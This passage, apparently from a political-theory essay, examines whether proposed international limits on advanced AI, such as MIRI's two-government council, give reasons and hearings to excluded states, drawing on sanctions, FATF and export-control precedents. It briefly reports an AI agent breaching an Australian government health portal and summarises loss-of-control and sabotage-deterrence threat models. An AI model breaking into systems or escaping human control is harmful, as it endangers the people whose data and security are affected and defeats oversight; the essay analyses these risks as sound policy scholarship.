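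In *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, Pettit (2024) replies to the proposal to combine them, "I can only enthuse." He denies that the citizens in his theory are passive. He gives weight to a person's own judgement and testimony about whether they have reason to fear or defer to the powerful. He also argues that people who owed their protection to a benevolent elite would be secure only while that elite stayed benevolent, so they must share equally in control over whoever makes the laws.

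This answers much of Forst's criticism, and it leaves MIRI's Council with little support from Pettit. Both philosophers would object to two governments holding the power to make and change the rules, even if those governments used it well. Forst might still doubt Pettit's earlier optimism about unelected international bodies, where contestation has to make up for the lack of elections. That doubt is reasonable if the founders exclude some affected states, and weaker if every state helps to found the bodies.

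Forst and Pettit still differ about emergencies. Forst considers a person's right to justification a status that no other value can trump. Pettit treats respect as a very demanding good, but he accepts that one might override it to prevent what Robert Nozick called a "catastrophic moral horror", for example if killing someone were the only way to save millions. MIRI's team believes that superintelligence threatens everyone, so it could use this exception to defend a council of two.

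The exception covers only an act that is the sole way to prevent the catastrophe, and a government outside the agreement may well dispute that a particular strike meets that condition. If nobody has to hear the dispute, the members decide for themselves when the exception applies. An emergency might justify acting before a hearing, but it gives much less reason to refuse one afterwards, when delay no longer endangers anybody.

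### Experts and other unelected guardians

The commission that sets training thresholds faces another objection. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people do not govern themselves if they have to defer blindly to others. They defer blindly when they must do what someone else decides and cannot bring those decisions into line with what they could endorse on reflection. She therefore criticises proposals to hand political decisions to experts, even experts who would make better choices. Citizens who disagree would have to obey without having been persuaded, and the policy might not work without their cooperation.

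She has a similar objection to letting small groups of randomly chosen citizens make decisions. The members learn a good deal and may change their minds, and then they no longer think like the people they represent. Everyone else would have to trust conclusions they had not reached themselves. This is a stronger objection to giving Fishkin's polls the power to decide than to Pettit's use of them to inform governments' decisions.

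Pettit can reply that his commissions must publish reasons and that people can challenge them, so the deference is not blind. Lafont herself defends judicial review because it lets a citizen demand a public justification even when most people would rather ignore her. Their positions are close as long as a challenge has a real chance of success. But a right to challenge the commission does little for a government like Tuvalu's, which could not tell when to use it. If the government hired its own experts, Lafont's worry would apply at home, because citizens would have to trust those experts.

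The political theorist Nadia Urbinati objects to the ideal of impartiality behind such bodies. In "Unpolitical Democracy" (2010), she criticises theorists, Pettit among them, who want to move decisions from partisan politics to institutions that resemble courts. She argues that votes count equally however well the voters judge, and that once good judgement becomes the qualification for taking part, most people are left to watch and complain. Richard Bellamy, himself a republican, argues similarly in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) that people disagree about rights, and about which reasons should count, as deeply as about anything else in politics. When a court settles such questions, a few judges vote on them in place of millions of citizens. He thinks competition between parties for equal votes protects better against domination, because it forces each side to listen to the other.

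Both objections have force against Pettit's claim that judges and commissioners are likely to follow public reasons. Like Neyer's arbiter, an appeals panel that weighed survival against development would be taking sides. Bellamy's argument also shows that contestation favours the well organised, because a successful appeal takes lawyers, time and information, whereas in an election everyone gets one vote.

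Pettit replies that his theory does not fix the institutions in advance. He proposes commissions only where politicians are strongly tempted to decide for bad reasons, and he leaves it to evidence whether a particular commission does better. He also keeps elections, while Urbinati and Bellamy mainly fear that commissions will displace them. MIRI's Council has no equal vote to displace. A tribunal open to outsiders would take nothing away from Brazilians or Kenyans, except perhaps some of the urgency of their demand for a vote. The two critics do show that a tribunal would be a poor reason for refusing a vote if one were on offer.

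### The test of international practice

The criticism of Pettit's international theory that bears most directly on unelected world bodies is *“Globalising Sovereignty”?* (2015), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*. It compares the theory's assumptions with the practice of international law, mostly economic law, and asks which of them need revision. Pettit had warned in 2002 that he was no expert on international institutions.

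Investment arbitration, one of the article's examples, resembles contestation in his sense in that a foreign company can challenge a government's decision before an independent tribunal. But a local company usually cannot, and the tribunal may limit what an elected government can do. The awards can also be enormous. In 2014, three related tribunals ordered Russia to pay over $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The tribunals give their reasons to the parties, and under the main convention the full award is published only if the parties consent, but the rules now require the publication of excerpts from the legal reasoning.

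The article also cites cases in which companies challenged public health or environmental measures, including Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes. Critics suspect that the threat of such cases discourages governments from regulating at all. If they are right, the companies would have what Pettit calls inhibitory control, which works as he describes but may serve a sectional interest against public reasons. A channel for complaints does not protect people from factions if a faction is better placed to use it, and a chip tribunal that heard cases from Nvidia as well as Malaysia might soon have this problem.

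Other examples suggest that governments cannot always protect their own interests when they found institutions. In the early 2000s, the UN's trade and development agency organised week-long rounds in which many poor countries negotiated investment treaties in bulk. A state that signs several treaties in a week has legally consented to them, but it can have had little influence on the procedures that will later bind it. If an AI agreement offered chips in return for quick signatures, its new members might have no more influence than those states did.

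A fair hearing does not always control the powerful, either. Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice over its support for the Contra rebels and its mining of Nicaraguan harbours, and the court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance. Nicaragua had public reasons, published evidence and a respected court on its side, so it met Pettit's three preconditions about as well as any weak state could hope to.

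Pettit could say that his proviso already excludes such cases, because no body in which one state can veto enforcement against itself is free from domination. This is consistent, but it means his optimism applies to far fewer institutions. Applied strictly, the proviso would also exclude almost any AI agreement that Washington and Beijing would be willing to sign.

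## How existing international bodies give reasons to outsiders

Few international bodies meet Pettit's condition that no country or group of countries dominates them. Some that clearly fail it still publish reasons, hear complaints and occasionally reverse their decisions. Their records show what outsiders can get from a body that a few powerful states control, and what made those states concede it.

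### Administrative law beyond the state

In the 1990s, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles in the way American law required. Malaysia, Thailand, India and Pakistan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998, its Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but objected that the United States had given the exporting countries no formal opportunity to be heard or to answer the case against them. The United States changed its procedure and kept the restriction. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001.

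*The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart 2005) treats the shrimp case as part of a wider development. It defines global administrative law as the mechanisms, principles and practices that make global administrative bodies accountable, especially through transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s* (Kingsbury 2020) traces the field back to this definition. The field covers rules and decisions that are neither treaties nor settlements of disputes between states. Many bodies make them, including UN committees, networks of central bankers, some private organisations such as sports federations, and national agencies whose decisions have effects abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security seems to be one of these agencies.

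In practice, these requirements apply unevenly. A sports body that bans an athlete for doping must give a written, reasoned decision, but Kingsbury and colleagues found that global bodies did not usually give reasons for general rules. One exception they mention is the Basel Committee, which coordinates bank regulation. When it revised its capital requirements, it posted drafts online, invited comments and gave reasons for each new version. National law also often sets lower standards for security matters, and they advise careful thought before copying that exception globally. AI limits are general rules that governments defend on security grounds, so they are among the rules for which international bodies are least likely to give reasons.

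Malaysia would find it hard to challenge the American chip rule at the WTO as it once challenged the American ban on shrimp imports. WTO law contains an exception for essential security interests, which the United States insists on interpreting for itself, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

### A standard short of global democracy

A body can follow good procedures and still lack the right to make rules. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask when an international institution has the right to rule, given that the world lacks the shared public and political structures that global democracy would need. They argue that the consent of states does not settle the question. A tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies does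 not settle it either, because weak democracies can hardly refuse to join the WTO and democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners.

Their alternative, the Complex Standard, combines several requirements:

- *Consent.* Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should continue to consent. A few refusals need not defeat an institution, particularly if a state refuses because the institution restrains its own injustice.
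- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- *Comparative benefit.* It must provide something that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
- *Integrity.* Its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.
- *Disclosure and contestation.* It must publicly justify its more consequential policies and release enough information for outsiders to challenge them. Outsiders must also be able to challenge its goals and the choice of whom it answers to.

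Disclosure matters because outsiders can seldom check the other requirements directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to a used-car buyer, who may reasonably conclude that something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. They also object to treating accountability as a good in itself. The World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. MIRI's Executive Council would likewise answer effectively to Washington and Beijing.

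MIRI could find some support in Buchanan and Keohane's standard. They treat moral acceptability, benefit and integrity as presumptions, so an institution might fail one or two of them and still be legitimate if the alternatives were grim and it had the will to improve. A council that prevented human extinction would have an enormous comparative benefit. However, their standard is undemanding partly because global institutions generally do not use force. Legitimacy in their sense gives people only reasons to follow an institution's rules or not to interfere with it, which is weaker than the authority that states claim. A council whose members may bomb data centres claims more, and would need to meet a higher standard.

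### People on the terrorism sanctions list

In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with Al-Qaida and the Taliban. Every state then had to freeze his assets. The committee gave him no warning, evidence or hearing. Only a government could ask the committee to remove a name, and any one of the committee's fifteen members could block the request.

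The first improvement came after three Swedish citizens of Somali descent asked a European Union court to annul the EU regulation that put their listing into effect. The court refused them interim relief in May 2002. Soon afterwards, the committee removed two of the three from the list and adopted a general procedure through which a government could present a listed person's case, according to Kingsbury and colleagues. Kingsbury and colleagues call this procedure highly problematic because the listed person had no rights in it and depended on a government's help.

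Kadi sued as well. An EU court ruled against him in 2005, holding that it had almost no power to review measures that the Security Council required. The European Court of Justice reversed that decision in September 2008, holding that EU regulations must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out Security Council measures. It annulled the freeze on his assets because nobody had told him the grounds or let him answer them. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of the committee's reasons, considered his comments and listed him again. The EU courts annulled this second listing too. In its final judgment, in July 2013, the Court of Justice found that most of the stated reasons were specific enough, but that the authorities had produced no evidence to support them.

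These judgments could not change the UN's list, but they could stop 27 countries from enforcing part of it, so EU governments faced conflicting demands from the Council and their own judges. In December 2009, the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official to whom anyone on the list can apply directly. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, discusses it with the petitioner and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all the committee's members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council. Neither body appears to have overridden such a recommendation. Kadi petitioned the Ombudsperson, and the committee removed him in October 2012, eleven years after listing him.

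According to the United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), the office had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September 2024, and 102 of them had reached a decision. The earlier counts in United Nations (2019) and United Nations (2021) show how the results have changed.

| Period | Decided | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2019 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
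| February 2019 to the 2021 report | 14 | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| The 2021 report to September 2024 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| Total | 102 | 71 | 31 | 70% |

The procedure clearly changes outcomes, since the 71 successful petitions removed 66 people and 28 organisations from the list. But the 70 percent success rate does not show that most people on the list should be removed, because those with good cases are more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also considers whether there are grounds for a listing now, so a petitioner can succeed because he has broken with a group he once supported. The success rate may have fallen only because the strongest cases came first. The numbers are also small. United Nations (2018) gives the same totals as the report a year later, so the committee decided no petitions in between. The post of Ombudsperson had been vacant for nearly a year.

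Listed people now get reasons, a hearing after they are listed and a review that is almost binding. They get no notice beforehand, since a warning would let them move their money. The evidence is often secret. By 2024, the Ombudsperson's office had 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified material, but in the two cases it completed that spring and summer, seven governments did not reply to its questions. When the committee refuses a petition, it never publishes the petitioner's name. The Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, received no new petitions in those six months, and he suspects that many listed people do not know the office exists. The Council renewed the office's mandate in June 2024 for only three years. People on the UN's other sanctions lists have to use a weaker procedure.

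The committee is slow to correct its list when no one petitions it. In May 2026, it removed seven entries, including those of two Pakistani men, reportedly dead, whom it had listed in December 2001 (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries*, 2026). Reviews in 2010, 2019 and 2022 had left both men on the list, perhaps partly because the committee wants proof of a death and of what has happened to the assets. In July 2026, the committee also corrected a Ugandan woman's birth date by seven years, more than three months after listing her (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry*, 2026).

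### A rule for every state

The Security Council has also made general rules. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control exports of related materials. At the time, 176 of the UN's 191 members had no seat on the Council and so no vote. They had promised in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions, though few probably expected those decisions to require new national laws. The resolution also binds countries that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is probably the closest precedent for a worldwide limit on AI.

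The five permanent members of the Security Council worked for months on the text of Resolution 1540, which aimed to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, before they showed it to the ten elected members in March 2004. Governments outside the Council pressed for an open debate, and about fifty states spoke at one on 22 April. The sponsors argued that existing treaties dealt mainly with what states did, that terrorists could exploit the gap, and that a new treaty would take too long. India replied that it would not accept externally prescribed norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. Others doubted that the Council had any right to legislate, or complained that the draft focused on terrorists and included little on disarmament by the nuclear powers.

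The sponsors made some changes in response to objections, including a reference in the preamble to states' disarmament obligations, but kept the main duties. Pakistan, an elected member and earlier critic, voted for the final text. States outside the Council had a few weeks' notice, public reasons and a hearing, but nobody could review the result.

States outside the Security Council had more influence over how Resolution 1540 was applied than over its adoption. Each state writes its own laws under the resolution, and the committee that monitors them cannot punish anyone and relies on national reports and offers of assistance. By 2022, around 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least one report, though a report is weak evidence that a country guards its laboratories. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032. This suggests that a rule made without most states' consent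 can win wide formal compliance if states can decide how to apply it. An AI limit would leave them less discretion, since one laboratory in a badly supervised country could defeat its purpose.

Non-members can now also comment on how the Council describes its own work. Pakistan met the wider UN membership in January 2026 before drafting the introduction to the Council's report on 2025 (United Nations, 2026). The Council adopted the report in May, and its president presented it to all UN members in the General Assembly (United Nations, 2026). The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) welcomed that the introduction reflected several issues states had raised in January, including the use of the veto. This gives non-members a real hearing, but only on an account of past decisions, and the veto has not changed.

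If the Council imposed an AI limit in the same way, the limit would bind states that had never signed an AI treaty, which MIRI's draft cannot do by itself. The resolution would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Control would still be far from equal, but many more governments would have to agree than under a council of two.

### Countries on the money-laundering lists

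The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about forty members. Its recommendations are not a treaty, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, mostly through regional bodies that have much less say over their content.

In 2000 and 2001, the FATF examined 47 countries and territories and publicly named 23 of them as non-cooperative. None was a member at the time. Members told their banks to take special care with business from the listed places and threatened further measures against any that did not reform. Kingsbury and colleagues note that the FATF let these governments comment before it listed them. By October 2006, all 23 had passed enough new laws to come off the list.

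Almost every country belongs to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose board thought the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) was being too coercive in naming non-cooperative countries. In 2002, the board agreed to assess countries against the FATF's standards on the understanding that the FATF would not start another round of naming. Outsiders gained some protection because they were represented, though unequally, in an organisation whose help the FATF wanted.

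The FATF later resumed listing countries under a more regular procedure. It now normally gives a country with a poor assessment at least a year to improve and meets its officials before deciding. If it still lists the country, it publishes the weaknesses and an agreed plan for fixing them. By early 2025, by the FATF's count, it had reviewed 139 countries and territories, named 114 and removed 86 of those after reforms. It has also listed some of its own members, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. Listing members partly meets the objection from reciprocity, which was hard to answer while only outsiders appeared on the list.

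Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put a country on its "grey list", the milder of its two lists. Many of the countries on it were poor and had small financial sectors. After years of complaints, the FATF announced in October 2024 that it would concentrate on its own members, on rich countries and on places with large financial sectors, and would give the least developed countries more time.

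Listed governments get notice, reasons and a hearing, but no independent body can overturn a listing. The members, who can include a listed country's rivals, decide by consensus. Pakistan, which is not a member, was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. In 2021, India's foreign minister reportedly told party colleagues that his government had ensured Pakistan stayed on the list. The official reasons may well have been sound, since Pakistan's controls had real gaps, but Pakistan had no impartial judge to hear a complaint about the motive.

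The 86 removals from the FATF's list differ in kind from the Ombudsperson's 71 successful petitions. A country normally gets off the FATF's list by doing what the FATF asked, whereas a petitioner can get off the terrorism list by showing that the evidence against him is inadequate.

### What an AI body could copy

An AI limit would be a general rule, but the body enforcing it would also make many decisions about individual parties. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could refuse to approve a laboratory's training run, and the Coalition Technical Body might conclude that a country was hiding chips. As with sanctions listings, these decisions depend on particular facts, and an official like the Ombudsperson could review them. The official could examine classified evidence withheld from the laboratory, question both sides, and say whether the evidence supported the decision.

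The 60-day rule would be worth copying too. An independent reviewer's recommendation to approve a training run would then take effect unless Washington and Beijing both agreed to refuse, whereas under the draft either can block the run alone. The two governments would worry about mistakes, because a dangerous model is hard to recall once it has spread, while a committee can refreeze a bank account. They might accept the rule more readily for chip sales to monitored data centres, where inspectors could still intervene.

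Any such review would have to be much faster than Kadi's, because after eleven years the chips a company had asked to buy would be obsolete. Even the present procedure normally takes more than six months.

An AI body could adopt the FATF's practice of publishing in advance what a listed country must do to get off the list. MIRI's draft restricts chip sales to non-parties because they have not joined. An AI body could instead lift the restrictions for any country that passed the same inspections as members, even if it had not joined. The restrictions would then depend on what a country did with its chips, and a government that objected to the Council could still show that its laboratories were safe.

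This kind of review is harder to apply to general limits. An Ombudsperson can assess whether there is enough evidence that a man finances terrorism, but a limit of 10^24 operations applies to everyone, so Kenya's complaint would be that the rule itself is unfair. Courts tend to be less receptive to such complaints. In 2021, the EU's highest court allowed Venezuela to challenge an EU ban on selling it equipment that its government might use for repression. Venezuela lost the case in 2023, partly because the lower court held that the EU did not have to hear Venezuela before adopting a measure of general scope. A state that cannot buy chips under a general embargo could expect the same ruling.

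Ordinary regulation offers better models for general rules. Esty (2006) recommends published drafts with a comment period, a clearly identified decision-maker and documented decisions. The Basel Committee's replies to comments show that an international body can work this way. For AI, the comment period would have to come before the rule took effect, unlike in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's handling of its 2026 chip rule. An emergency change to a training threshold could take effect before the comment period, if the change expired unless the Council answered the comments.

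An AI body could also let a panel test general rules without asking it to decide what is fair overall. Trade law already requires some restrictions to fit their stated purpose and to limit trade no more than is reasonably necessary. A panel could ask whether a ceiling of 16 unmonitored H100 chips is needed to prevent superintelligence, or whether a higher ceiling with random inspections would work as well. This test would catch rules stricter than their purpose requires, but it would not help a country that rejected the purpose or thought the leading powers had kept too much for themselves.

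Rule-makers are unlikely to offer all this unprompted. The Security Council created the Ombudsperson after European judges put the enforcement of its sanctions list at risk, and the IMF had leverage over the FATF because the FATF wanted its help. In AI, the supply of chips gives some governments and courts similar leverage. If the EU enforced an AI agreement by forbidding the Dutch company ASML to supply a particular factory in Malaysia, the factory's owner might be able to demand evidence in an EU court, as Kadi did. American courts offer much less, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it, including those about chip licences, from the ordinary rules of judicial review.

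## The reasons publicly given for limiting the spread of advanced AI

A court or ombudsperson reviewing an AI rule would start with the reasons its makers gave for it. Many such reasons have been published in research papers, regulations, testimony and the statements governments issue after summits. Most were meant to persuade Congress, a rival power or voters at home, and few were written with the foreign ministries of countries like Kenya or Malaysia in mind. The people who gave these reasons may also have had motives they didn't state.

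The reasons fall into five kinds. People could lose control of highly capable AI, terrorists could use it for biological or cyber attacks, or a race to develop it could push great powers into conflict. Chips and models could also be stolen or smuggled. One country and its allies may also want to stay ahead in AI.

### Losing control

MIRI makes the fullest argument based on loss of control. Scher and colleagues begin with the claim of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, but their case for a treaty does not depend on it. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and that governments should refuse to accept even that. In the nuclear industry and elsewhere, governments already take strict precautions against accidents that are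 hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. They give a similar reason for restricting research. By their estimate, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and in the fifth year the figure would fall below the draft's threshold for supervising training. If research continued, consumer computers would eventually be enough to train such a model, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers.

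Scher and colleagues give a different reason for letting two governments decide. Decision-making power in the draft "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", and since no halt could work without the United States and China, "their strategic interests must be accommodated". Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign "once they understand AI risks better", with incentives and sanctions for the reluctant. They treat hesitation as a sign that a government has not yet understood the danger, and do not discuss governments that understand it but object to the Council.

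Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear the same thing but don't believe a moratorium would hold. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They worry most about AI systems that improve their successors faster than people can supervise, and they think a single loss of control could endanger everyone. As a standard of caution, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. MIRI's 10 percent is more than 30,000 times higher. They expect governments to cheat on a moratorium unless somebody threatens force, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid.

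The governments of China and the United States have also begun to speak of control. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. These are reasons for the two countries to restrain themselves, and neither account mentions restraining others.

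### Biological and cyber attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that capable AI could help small groups engineer pathogens or attack power grids, and that attackers have the advantage in both cases. They write that "all nations have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists." Any government could accept that claim, since an epidemic started in one country would soon reach the rest.

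They also propose denying chips to "rogue actors", which include "terrorist groups and small pariah states". They argue that influencing the intentions of great powers is enough because great powers can be deterred, but that others must limit the capabilities of rogue actors, who are less predictable. Measures against smuggling would keep decisions "in the hands of more responsible states". A small country would want to know who decides which states are responsible.

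The US government applied the misuse argument most widely in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office in January 2025. The White House warned in the accompanying fact sheet that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist abuses such as mass surveillance. The rule exempted 18 close allies from most limits, capped the number of advanced chips that most other countries could buy, and kept a near-total ban on sales to countries under an arms embargo. According to Holland & Knight, it also controlled the weights of some models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

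The same fact sheet called it essential that the world's AI run on "American rails". Countries in the middle tier could raise their caps by signing agreements with Washington that aligned their controls with American ones. Washington therefore gave these countries two reasons for the caps, that they might let a dangerous technology leak and that they might buy their AI from a non-American supplier.

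MIRI treats misuse as a supporting reason. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce the danger of engineered pathogens, mass unemployment and war, and that people who are not worried about misaligned AI could favour it for those reasons.

### Conflict between great powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals, because it could either lose control of the AI and endanger everybody or keep control and dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage any such project, first by spying and quiet interference with training, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists.

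Deterrence gives them another reason to keep chips from third parties. It depends on a few cautious governments that understand one another's threats, and it would weaken if "rogue regimes or extremist factions" got hold of large numbers of chips. They propose several measures to keep the standoff stable, including inspecting one another's projects and building data centres far from cities. The last measure would be of little use to Singapore, which has no land far from a city.

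Washington and Beijing give a milder version of this reason for their own talks. In late September 2026 they announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also hoped to show how two nations could reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". That phrase is the closest his reported remarks come to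 addressing the other 191 members of the United Nations.

Ten days later Trump went further, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. None of these official statements gives a reason for binding a third country, and the plan so far may not involve doing so.

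Third countries already have an interest in the incident channel, though. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in the US or China would likely trigger a warning. The article also mentions that Australia has reported a breach of a government health data portal by an OpenAI agent. That breach would not meet Triolo's trigger because it happened in neither country.

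### Smuggling, rented chips and stolen models

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, tracking each one and allowing sales only to "legitimate actors for legitimate purposes". They want similar protection for model weights, since a thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. MIRI's team also worries that inspections could themselves leak sensitive information, and lists this among the drawbacks of its own treaty.

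In current American regulation, the main reason for restricting third countries is that chips may pass through them to somebody else. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries by saying that they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The bureau is concerned that Chinese companies and others from embargoed countries might use American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and it doesn't accuse any of the five countries of wanting a dangerous model.

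The rule's summary does not connect that threat to an epidemic, a cyberattack or an AI that escapes control. The nearest thing to an explanation is the exemption for systems that recommend products or videos. The bureau exempts them from the new data-centre control because it thinks they do not pose the same danger as training advanced models.

The bureau warns other governments directly that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence duties or a lower status in the American export system. The law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that the five-country duty belongs to the part of the regulations headed "Regional stability", and that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting one other senior official. So a government not on the list has reason to care about the standard for being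 added.

### Staying ahead

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the biggest AI risk for America was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Five months later, he described the dialogue with Beijing as a guard against shared risks, and he may well hold both views.

In a paper comparing two scenarios for 2028, the American AI company Anthropic makes a political argument for keeping a lead in AI. "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment," it argues, because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for everyone. It credits export controls with protecting democracies' advantage in computing power and urges them not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Unlike the other reasons for a lead, this one includes a claimed benefit for people outside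 the leading countries, who would live under better rules than a leading authoritarian state would write.

Others speak more plainly of national advantage. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in June, defended export controls as a way to preserve America's "technological, economic, and national-security advantages". He said America must win the AI race with China and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence of both the risks and the opportunities. His argument concerns China, and a country such as Thailand would be relevant only as a place through which chips might leak to China.

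Washington think tanks have written more openly about countries in between. In a July 2025 report on AI exports, the Center for a New American Security recommended tougher controls on China and a campaign for "drawing swing states more closely into the U.S. orbit" (CNAS (2025)). One proposed method was to give other countries attractive AI applications to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning their interest in building their own. This argument would hold even if those countries' own projects were perfectly safe.

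The bureau's press release on the November rule also mixes the two. BIS calls the United States the global leader in advanced computing and promises to promote American technology abroad, while keeping sensitive parts of it from those who would threaten national security. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States at all, and announced penalties for those that tried. His reported remarks include no safety reason for this. If he carried it out, Malaysia and Brazil would lose far more than they do under the licence rule.

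Scher and colleagues, unusually, count the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their proposal, alongside the beneficial AI that a halt would forgo and the cost to industry. Hendrycks and colleagues are somewhere in between. They warn that an attempt at a monopoly would provoke attack, but they also aim to ensure that "the broader Western world remains at the forefront", which they state in the same sentence as the aim of preventing catastrophic misuse.

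### The intended readers

The texts differ a good deal in whom they were written for and in what part other countries play.

| Text | Main audience | How outsiders appear | Risk and advantage in one text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Governments, above all in Washington and Beijing | As future members to be persuaded, or as a threat to the halt | Yes, with the lost American lead as a cost |
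| Hendrycks and colleagues | National security officials | As partners against terrorism, or as possible rogues | Yes |
| AI Diffusion Rule and fact sheet (2025) | Exporters and foreign governments | Addressed, with an offer of higher caps | Yes |
| November 2026 rule and press release | Exporters, data centres and foreign governments | Addressed, mostly with warnings | Yes |
| US and Chinese statements on their dialogue | Each other and the public at home | Almost entirely ignored | Yes, in Bessent's speech |
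| CNAS | The US government | Discussed as countries to win over | Yes |

The table may be a little unfair to the dialogue, since two governments setting up a hotline have no obvious duty to explain it to Peru. Their silence would be harder to excuse if the dialogue produced guardrails that applied to Peruvians. Even the texts that address outsiders mainly set out what they must do to keep or improve their access. The two American rules invite comments from anyone, but neither offers an excluded government its own reply.

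### What other governments have replied

The European Commission responded to the Diffusion Rule on the day the White House announced it. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 exempted allies, although the members share a single market. The Commission said it was concerned, and argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. It thus directly rejected the stated reason for restricting countries like Poland and Portugal.

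Four months later, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The middle-tier countries' own objection had become part of the official American reasoning. It is hard to say how much their protests contributed, because Nvidia and other American firms had also lobbied hard against the rule. The new administration did not say that the fact sheet had exaggerated the risks. The five countries that now need licences had all been in the middle tier.

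Malaysia has mostly tried to remove the grounds for suspicion. In July 2025 it began to require permits for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that shortly before the November rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United States put Malaysia on the list anyway. The American reason may still be sincere, since a disclosure requirement announced a few days earlier could hardly have stopped any smuggling yet.

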